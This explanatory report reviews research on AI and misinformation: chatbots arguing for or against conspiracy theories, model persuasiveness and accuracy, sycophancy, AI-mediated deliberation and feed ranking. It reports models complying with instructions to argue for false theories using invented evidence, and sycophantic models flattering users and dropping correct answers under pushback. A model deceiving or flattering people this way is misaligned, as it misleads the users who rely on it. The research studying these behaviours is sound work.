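Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this by having chatbots argue for and against conspiracy theories. In their first three studies, 2,724 people in the United States each named a theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. GPT-4o then argued either against the theory or for it ("bunking"). An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In the first two studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side.

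The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, and the difference in size could easily be chance. The standard GPT-4o gave similar results in the second study, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. It argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, so OpenAI's safeguards at the time made almost no difference.

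Debunking produced more very large changes than bunking. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after bunking. Part of that gap may come from the scale. The average starting belief was 55, which left more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could have risen by 40 points.

People also seemed to like the bunking AI more. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after debunking. They had chosen theories they half believed, so the bunking AI was telling them their suspicions had merit. The difference in trust is small, though, and the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies reports slightly more trust after debunking. Either the paper misstates that result or the difference does not hold across models.

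The fourth study also measured willingness to share. It used four newer models, all since superseded, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Change in belief | Supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
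| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, although three of the four companies had not. Among the models that complied, Claude raised belief the most and had the smallest share of false claims. The models differ in many other ways, but there is no sign here that models with a larger share of false claims were more persuasive.

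True claims had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 points after debunking, but rose by less than 9 points after bunking by Claude or Grok. Neither rise was statistically significant, and Gemini produced no significant change. People may be willing to entertain a theory in private without wanting to be publicly associated with it. If bunking and debunking chatbots each talked to the same number of unsure people, the number willing to share the theory would probably fall.

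### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but bunking raised it by only 4.6, a little over a third of its effect in the second study. The proportion of false claims in bunking conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so the model could evidently distinguish its doubtful claims from the rest. The researchers recruited the samples for the two studies separately, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop in bunking's effect.

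The instruction weakened bunking in two ways. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, bunking kept about 64% of its earlier effect. The paper attributes the drop in bunking's overall effect largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides, but on these figures they account for slightly less than half of it, and weaker persuasion in the other conversations accounts for the rest.

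This is an easy safeguard against a model misleading people by accident or because a careless developer told it to be persuasive. It offers little protection against someone who wants to mislead, because they write the model's instructions.

### Misleading people with true facts

Bunking still worked to some extent under the accuracy instruction, because true facts can support a false conclusion. Suppose a chatbot argues that the hospital has run out of insulin. It could say that the hospital flooded this week, that insulin spoils if it gets too warm, and that a supplier missed a delivery last month, while leaving out the pharmacist who says the fridges are full. If each of those statements were true, a fact-checker who examined them one by one would find nothing to correct.

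A small calculation shows how powerful selection can be. Suppose 20 independent facts bear on the story, 6 in its favour and 14 against, and each changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. A reader who starts at even odds and hears all 20 should end with odds of:

1.5⁶ / 1.5¹⁴ ≈ 0.04

That is about a 4% chance that the story is true. A reader who hears only the six supporting facts, and doesn't realise that somebody selected them, ends with odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and so thinks the story is 92% likely to be true.

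Costello and colleagues found signs of this even when the model was free to lie. In the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second. An accuracy instruction might work better if it covered the overall impression as well as each statement. It would have to make the model mention the best evidence against its own side, which would make the model much less persuasive.

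### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

A developer could also lower a model's accuracy unintentionally by making it more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 adults in Britain who each talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. The experiments can show whether persuasive models use accurate claims, but not whether true conclusions persuade people more than false ones, because the issues were matters of opinion.

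Information density, the number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation, best explained how persuasive the model was. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies, which included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

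The researchers also trained models to persuade. In one method, they fine-tuned models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In another, they trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. The table shows the effects of these methods and of two other changes, in percentage points.

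| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 (average across models) | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. So listeners heard at least twice as many accurate claims under the facts-and-evidence prompt, but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

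The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, inaccurate claims also added nothing to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model uses its best-supported facts first and has to use doubtful ones as it adds more claims.

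This seems to conflict with the bunking experiments, in which GPT-4o became less persuasive when it had to be accurate. The difference in subject may explain why. A model can find plenty of true claims to support either side of a political issue, so it gains little by inventing more. Most conspiracy theories are false, so a model arguing for one soon runs out of good evidence. An accuracy rule should therefore help most with plainly false claims and least where both sides have a case.

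### Sycophancy

Outside these experiments, people mostly ask an assistant a question without telling it which side to take. The threat to accuracy then comes from sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answer less accurate. A sycophantic assistant will tend to confirm the insulin story to someone who believes it and deny it to a sceptic. This gives true claims no advantage over false ones, because the answer depends on what the user already thinks.

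Training on people's approval can cause this. Developers first train a model to predict text and then to imitate example answers. In a later stage, preference training, people compare two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to give more answers of the kind they chose. In the standard formula, this changes the odds of one answer against another as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

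Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. The reward gap reflects how often raters prefer the first answer, and β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a mistaken user over an equally well-written correction 55% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7, so a model that used to agree with 20% of mistaken users will agree with about 65%.

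The evidence that raters prefer agreeable answers is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research on Anthropic's preference data found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a modest effect in the same data, where raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a newer dataset, with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, and agreeing with a correct user isn't sycophancy. But on the public rating site Chatbot Arena, raters also favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships.

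Preference training may also be blamed too much for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Once the models had learned from example answers, but before any preference training, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. If this is typical, developers need to examine the example answers they choose as well as what raters like.

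Relying on live approval from users can still do damage. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update validated doubts and fuelled anger as well as flattering people. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage of OpenAI's post which says that some expert testers had felt something was off, but that the users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. A company that relied on user satisfaction alone would therefore have kept the update.

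OpenAI then promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. Newer models have lower sycophancy scores. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, according to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026).

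Sycophancy has become less of a problem but hasn't disappeared. In 2026, Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). An assistant can rarely point to a settled answer on these subjects, but models can also abandon correct answers to factual questions. When Yang and colleagues used users' objections to challenge their three models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, the final versions switched to a wrong answer 43% to 68% of the time. Those models are far smaller than the leading assistants, which may well be harder to sway.

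Giving an assistant information about its user may make matters worse, because it seems to move the assistant towards the user's view more than it helps the assistant change the user's mind. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that similar information made models only 0.4 points more persuasive.

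### What users know, and what they find out later

Developers control a model's instructions and training, but the advantage of true claims also depends on what the user already knows. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer puzzles about physics, probability and logic, then discuss some of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer. On the questions where students had been least confident, the model persuaded them slightly more often when it was wrong (82%) than when it was right (76%), a difference that could be due to chance. But in the students' first conversations, which were about answers they had felt sure of, the model changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

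People seem to need some knowledge of their own to notice a bad argument. It would be hard to convince a diabetic who collected insulin from the hospital this morning that the hospital has none. But most people who see the story know nothing about the hospital's stocks, so a false argument may persuade them as easily as a true one.

Corrections help too. After the bunking conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had probably misled them and had GPT-4o rebut its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the bunking conversation. One person's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after bunking, then fell to 10 after the correction. But these corrections came immediately and addressed the specific claims the person had just read. Outside an experiment, a chatbot's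 false claims usually stay in a private conversation where nobody else can correct them.

Without corrections, people also fail to learn which assistants to trust. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, students had four conversations with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. It then argued against an answer they had confidently got right. Students who had seen the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the previously reliable assistant 67% of the time and to the unreliable one 21% of the time. Among students who had received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

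The 67% also suggests a downside to reliability, because the assistant's good record made it more persuasive on the one question it got wrong. An assistant that people have found accurate on old rumours could mislead more people when it gets a new one wrong.

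## Does AI-assisted deliberation make groups more accurate, or only more agreed?

AI mediators can help small groups agree about politics, but the best-known one cannot check whether what a group agrees on is true. On tasks with a right answer, an AI facilitator made no clear difference to groups' accuracy in one experiment. In another, an AI facilitator greatly improved accuracy, mostly because the groups agreed more often.

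### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a statement that the members of a divided group can all support. Each member deals privately with the AI and never talks to the others. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

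1. Each of about five members spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Under this rule, near-identical drafts don't split the vote.
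5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves and write critiques of the one that comes top.
6. The LLM uses the critiques to write new statements, and the members rank those and choose between the old winner and the new one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind LLM, that the researchers trained further on earlier participants' ratings and rankings.

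In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one person in each to write a rival statement, with a bonus whenever the group preferred it. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and the AI's statements were about 20 words longer, which helped their rankings. But members still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

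The process also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, and this gap grew by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first of three samples. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. It seemed to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so private mediation, rather than AI specifically, may explain the effect.

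In April and May 2023, the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. It met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine issues. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the AI's statements caused these shifts. However, citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts, while the members of this one could learn only from each other's opinions.

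### A false statement that everyone likes

Suppose five residents have all seen the false post about the hospital running out of insulin, and they discuss whether its managers should resign. Two say yes and three say no. The winning statement reads: "The hospital should never have run out of insulin. Its managers should publish stock levels every week and resign if this happens again." All five like it. It settles their disagreement about the managers but repeats the false claim, because nobody disputed that the hospital had run out.

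Suppose one of the five is a diabetic who collected her insulin there this morning. If the other four still prefer the statement above, it wins by four votes to one. Her critique may change the next draft, since the Habermas Machine gives weight to minority views. On average, minorities made up 29% of a group and had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. But the winning revision could be "Residents deserve weekly figures on medicine stocks." This leaves out the false claim without correcting it, so the other four may still believe it. The group becomes more accurate only if the statement includes her reason and the others accept it.

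Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. A follow-up by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explains that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) likewise describes the system as a tool for people who are already informed. This choice is reasonable for questions about values, such as the voting age, but it leaves a serious gap for a platform trying to determine whether a post is true.

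### Politer arguments about guns

AI can also change only how people argue and leave the conclusion to them. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested this in October 2022 with 1,574 people in the United States. Each chatted online about gun regulation with somebody who disagreed. In some pairs, GPT-3 intercepted several of one person's messages and offered three rewordings of each. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate and one was simply more polite. People accepted a rewording about two-thirds of the time.

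Their partners rated the conversation 4 points higher on average than people in ordinary chats. They also became 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to hold and argue for their views, or about 6 points if the chat lasted long enough for all four planned interventions. The people who used the assistant became more respectful of opponents too, but didn't rate the conversation any better. Neither group's views on gun policy changed more than in ordinary chats. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

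Argyle and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's factual beliefs became more accurate. There is little reason to expect that they did, because the assistant changed the tone of each message but kept its content. It would also make a false claim more polite, and a courteous version of the insulin story might be harder to dismiss than a rude one. Politeness helps accuracy only if it gets people to listen to someone better informed whom they would otherwise have ignored.

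### Why exchanging reasons might help

Discussion should improve accuracy when members know different things, because together they have more evidence than any one of them does. Their mistakes may also cancel out. If five people each have a 60% chance of being right about the insulin story, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right 68% of the time. But if all five rely on the same post, the majority is no more reliable than one person. And if each has only a 40% chance of being right, an independent majority will be right 32% of the time. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) cites earlier research that credits diversity and independence for groups' accuracy and finds that the majority answer is often wrong.

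The quality of people's reasons does seem to matter. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups tended to move towards positions that members had supported aloud, and more so when the members justified them well. That favours true claims if they are easier to justify than false ones. But an argument's novelty made no such difference, which is less encouraging because something that only one member knows, such as the diabetic's trip to the pharmacy, is new to everyone else.

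Better evidence of learning comes from deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of people read balanced briefing papers, question experts and talk in small groups, without having to agree on anything. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that participants often know more about the issues afterwards. Much of that gain could come from the briefing papers and experts rather than the discussion.

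Software can run these meetings. Stanford's platform, which more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025, manages the queue of speakers, privately prompts quiet members and suggests arguments the group has barely discussed. In a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. Talking alone with an LLM may not bring opponents closer the way group deliberation can. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, while conversations with six LLMs did not.

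### Tests with a right answer

Psychologists use a "hidden profile" task to test whether groups pool their knowledge. Each member gets only some of the facts about several options, and the group can identify the best option only by combining those facts. Groups usually do badly because they spend their time discussing facts that everyone already has.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. Every member's facts favoured the same wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds to draw people out and keep track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, but 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of the others. The difference could easily be chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had added up the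 pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. Many of them therefore had enough information to choose the best city but still went with the one they had liked at the start.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a much better result. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a job. In some groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and, when it rated an intervention as likely to help, could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an early favourite. It was not told which candidate was best. With GPT-5's help, 56.5% of groups voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the group shared one facilitator or each member had a private one.

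A group could miss this target by agreeing on the wrong candidate or by failing to agree at all. Córdova and colleagues report how much GPT-5 raised the odds of a unanimous vote, and their figures imply these counts:

| Groups (46 of each kind) | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private facilitators | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

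Groups that agreed were right 65% of the time without a facilitator and 69% of the time with one. So most of the gain in correct verdicts came from more groups agreeing, and a unanimous vote was hardly better evidence of the right answer with a facilitator than without. The extra agreement was still worth having, since it brought 11 more correct verdicts for every three or four more wrong ones. But an outsider would see only that more groups were confident, and about three in ten of those groups were wrong.

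The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. GPT-5 is a newer model, and it challenged early favourites, while GPT-4o mainly collected facts. The job task also had an explicit rule for picking the winner. The most important difference may be that no wrong answer began with a majority in the job task, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, while in the city task everyone initially leaned towards the same wrong answer. A false rumour is usually more like the city task, because people who discuss it have often seen the same post. The city task's weaker result is therefore the better guide to how a group would handle the insulin story, though somebody should repeat that task with a newer model and a devil's advocate.

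Experiments on groups made up only of LLM agents have had similar results. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that discussion pushed groups further in whichever direction the first shared evidence pointed. People may behave differently, but the finding matters for any platform considering replacing a human panel with chatbots.

### Summarising thousands of opinions

Five people can't speak for a platform's users, so several systems try to summarise the views of much larger groups. On Pol.is, participants submit short statements and vote on other people's, and the software groups voters with similar opinions to show where they agree and differ. The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* describes two newer projects. Talk to the City used AI to gather voters' views during an election for governor of Tokyo, and Engaged California sought common ground after the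 state's wildfires. LLMs can read far more contributions than a human mediator, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to write them and come back as the discussion develops.

In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest extending the Habermas Machine in tiers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. Members could check the statement at each level for views that nobody expressed, which is easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions. The researchers do not test this in the paper, and they warn that seeking approval from very large groups may produce short, bland statements.

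Tiers would also give an inconvenient fact more chances to be dropped. If the diabetic's evidence had an even chance of surviving each of the three rounds, it would reach the final statement one time in eight. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) observed a similar loss among LLM agents, which dropped critical facts as they converged. Clay Shirky of New York University, on a panel transcribed by The UnPopulist, worries that companies will build AI for groups that hides disagreement because people like to feel united. This would be sycophancy towards a whole group. A summary that reported "four of us believe the hospital has no insulin, and one of us collected some today" would be less satisfying than a consensus but much more useful to anyone deciding whether to share the post.

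### What a platform would have to build

Such discussions would have only a tiny direct effect on what spreads. Stanford's platform took about seven years to reach 30,000 participants, while the fake airport video alone got 6.8 million views. Neither the Habermas Machine studies nor the gun-policy experiment recorded what people shared afterwards. To affect a claim's spread, a group's conclusion would have to reach people who took no part, for example as a statement shown under a post making the claim.

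It would also have to arrive within the first few hours, before most reposts happen. A group can finish a Habermas Machine session in 15 minutes, so a panel already on call could be quick enough. The cost looks manageable if the platform is selective about which posts it sends to panels. Five people working for 15 minutes is 1.25 hours of work per post. X's shortest list of requests for notes has roughly 430 posts a day, which would take about 540 hours of work and cost under $8,000 at the $14.40 an hour that Alsobay and colleagues typically paid. The longest list has about 24,000 posts a day and would take 30,000 hours.

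Random selection would make it difficult for an organised group to pack a panel, but it is harder to make the panel's verdict depend on evidence, because randomly chosen members know little about the hospital's fridges. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose an AI "expert on tap" to supply reliable information, and a side discussion in which participants add context to each other's claims. The system would pass on only the context that wins broad support, so one side could block an accurate correction, as with X's notes. In a better design, members would judge the claim privately before they talk and see the best evidence on each side, and the platform would publish how many still disagreed at the end. The platform could then test panels on claims whose truth later became clear, and stop using them if their verdicts were no more accurate than their members' first judgements.

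Whoever writes the AI's instructions could still bias the result. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined the context that Grok generates and traced a bias against abortion to a single line in its guidelines. When the researchers removed that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Outsiders could look for the same problem in a panel's AI if the platform published the AI's instructions and the rejected drafts.

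## What happens when AI ranks the feed?

X ranks posts by how likely each reader is to react to them, and nothing in its published formula depends on whether a post is true. Adding accuracy to the formula could slow false posts more than notes do, because ranking affects everyone who might see a post and starts as soon as it is published. Nobody seems to have tested this on a live platform. Experiments with ranking have mostly measured hostility and satisfaction, and the closest study of how far unreliable content spreads is a simulation.

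### How a false post outranks a true one

An engagement ranker predicts how likely a reader is to take each of several actions on a post, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The weights in the table come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that X published in August 2026. The chances are invented examples for one reader of the two hospital posts.

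| Action | Weight | Insulin post (false) | Points | Flood post (true) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.02 | 6% | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.37 | | 0.28 |

The reader is more likely to like or share the flood post, but the insulin post ranks higher because people argue about it. The formula gives a reply the same weight whether it agrees with the post or corrects it. A diabetic who replies that she collected her insulin this morning may help the false post spread, because her reply can lead the model to predict that the post will draw more replies.

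Now add an accuracy term, w × a, where a is an AI system's estimate of the chance that the post is true. Suppose it gives the insulin post 0.2 and the flood post 0.8. The flood post comes first if:

0.28 + 0.8w > 0.37 + 0.2w, so w > 0.15

At that weight, accuracy adds 0.12 to the flood post's score, less than half of what engagement adds. But that weight is enough only if the accuracy estimates are far apart. If they were 0.45 and 0.55, as they might be in the first hour, w would have to exceed 0.9. An obviously true post, such as one saying that Tuesday follows Monday, would then score 0.9 even if nobody wanted to read it, and would outrank both hospital posts, which would score about 0.78.

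Multiplying the engagement score by the accuracy estimate avoids this, because a post with no expected engagement scores zero however true it is. The flood post then ranks higher if its accuracy estimate is at least 1.32 times the insulin post's (0.37/0.28). It would rank higher with estimates of 0.8 for the flood post and 0.2 for the insulin post, but not with 0.55 and 0.45.

X's formula contains an indirect check on accuracy. It gives a predicted report a weight of −234, so the insulin post would lose its lead if its predicted report rate rose by one reader in 2,600. But people can also report true posts that they dislike.

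### What X's ranker takes into account

X's feed ranker, which X (2026) calls a "Grok-based transformer", predicts what people will do from what they have liked, replied to and shared before. Its architecture is adapted from Grok-1, an early version of Grok, but Grok itself does not read and judge each post. The May 2026 description lists 15 predictions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports. None of them concerns accuracy, and the final filter covers deleted posts, spam, violence and gore.

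*A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about 60 predictions in the August code, followed by adjustments for things like repeated posts by one author and posts from accounts the reader does not follow. It mentions no adjustment for accuracy or for a community note. This fits the evidence that notes reduce views much less than they reduce reposts. A note may still lower a post's rank indirectly, if people stop reposting it and the model's predictions come to reflect that.

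X does use LLMs to read posts for other purposes, including detecting spam and enforcing its rules, and the results can affect a post's reach. Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled* describes code in which a Grok model scores certain replies from 0 to 3, and a 0 can lower a reply's ranking. X left the models' instructions out of the code release, saying that publishing them would make the system easier to game. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that some instruction mentions false claims.

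A newer feature shows how X could slow false posts without an accuracy weight. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that Grok's spam check labels posts that push people to reply and that, according to X's description of the label, predicted replies no longer count towards those posts' rank. Mick could not confirm that X had made this change. If X applied the same rule to posts it had good reason to think false, the insulin post would lose 0.25 points and fall to 0.12, well below the flood post.

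Notes don't affect ranking on Meta's platforms or TikTok either. Meta's older fact-checking programme did demote false posts. It was the clearest case of a large platform ranking posts partly by accuracy, but Meta has replaced it with notes in the United States.

### Experiments that changed the ranking

Engagement is a poor guide even to what users say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They asked each person to rate the top ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed (the chronological feed). The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Users valued the algorithm's political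 tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers chose from only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with more to choose from might do better. Still, a reader who believes the insulin story may not want to see a correction, especially from a political opponent, so ranking by stated preference could easily work against accuracy.

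Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used an LLM to rerank the feeds of real X users. In a ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that sent their feed to the researchers' server and returned it in a new order about three seconds later. The LLM scored political posts on eight signs of hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved posts with at least four of them further down the feed. This cut exposure to such posts by 91% and made these participants 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Another group saw more of these posts and became 2.5 points colder.

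One of the eight signs was biased evaluation of politicised facts, but the LLM did not check whether posts were true, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs were accurate. The experiment does show that LLMs can rerank live feeds quickly enough to be usable. Checking accuracy would be harder, because hostility is usually visible in a post's text, but the LLM would have to look up whether a hospital has insulin.

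The largest of these field experiments came closer to measuring accuracy. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, comparing the platforms' normal ranking with five alternatives. One alternative added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, raising news to as much as 15% of the feed. It slightly reduced hostility between parties, by 0.044 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on how much people knew about the news. People in this group also reported somewhat worse experiences.

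This is discouraging for the idea that showing people more reliable sources will make them better informed. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and many participants presumably did most of their scrolling on their phones. Knowledge of the news is also different from belief discernment, since someone could miss a question about the week's events and still recognise that the insulin story was false.

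None of these experiments could measure how much a claim's accuracy affects its spread, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most, while everyone else saw and shared posts as before. X could measure this by randomising posts instead of users, adding an accuracy term to the ranking scores of a random half of new posts for every reader. It could later compare how far the posts that turned out to be true and false spread in each half. This test would measure actual spread, although the two halves would affect each other somewhat because posts compete for places in the feed.

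### What a simulation found

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the 2023 version of X's ranker and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. They counted a post as low-credibility if it linked to a site on a list of unreliable publishers. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for low-credibility posts and 46% for posts linking to mainstream news. Low-credibility posts got more of their engagement from likes and reposts, and under the ranker's formula these quick reactions can make up for a lack of replies.

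Changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between the two kinds of post, and sometimes widened it. But in the simulation, a threshold that held back posts with too few predicted replies and quotes moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing engagement.

The result deserves caution because Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, which replies to political posts on X may not be. The threshold also would not stop the insulin post, which draws plenty of replies. In the real data, low-credibility posts averaged only about a third as many views as posts linking to mainstream news. The simulation suggests that the formula makes that gap smaller than it could be, not that X mostly shows people unreliable sources.

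### How far AI-generated falsehoods travel

AI can also produce the misleading posts that a feed ranks. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 82,076 posts on X that received displayed notes between January 2023 and January 2025. An LLM used the notes to identify 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as containing AI-generated material, mostly images and videos.

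These posts were significantly more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, although they tended to come from smaller accounts. They were more often entertaining, and an LLM rated them less believable and less harmful. People may share a striking fake picture because it is funny, without believing it or expecting anyone else to. Engagement ranking would reward this kind of sharing as much as sincere sharing.

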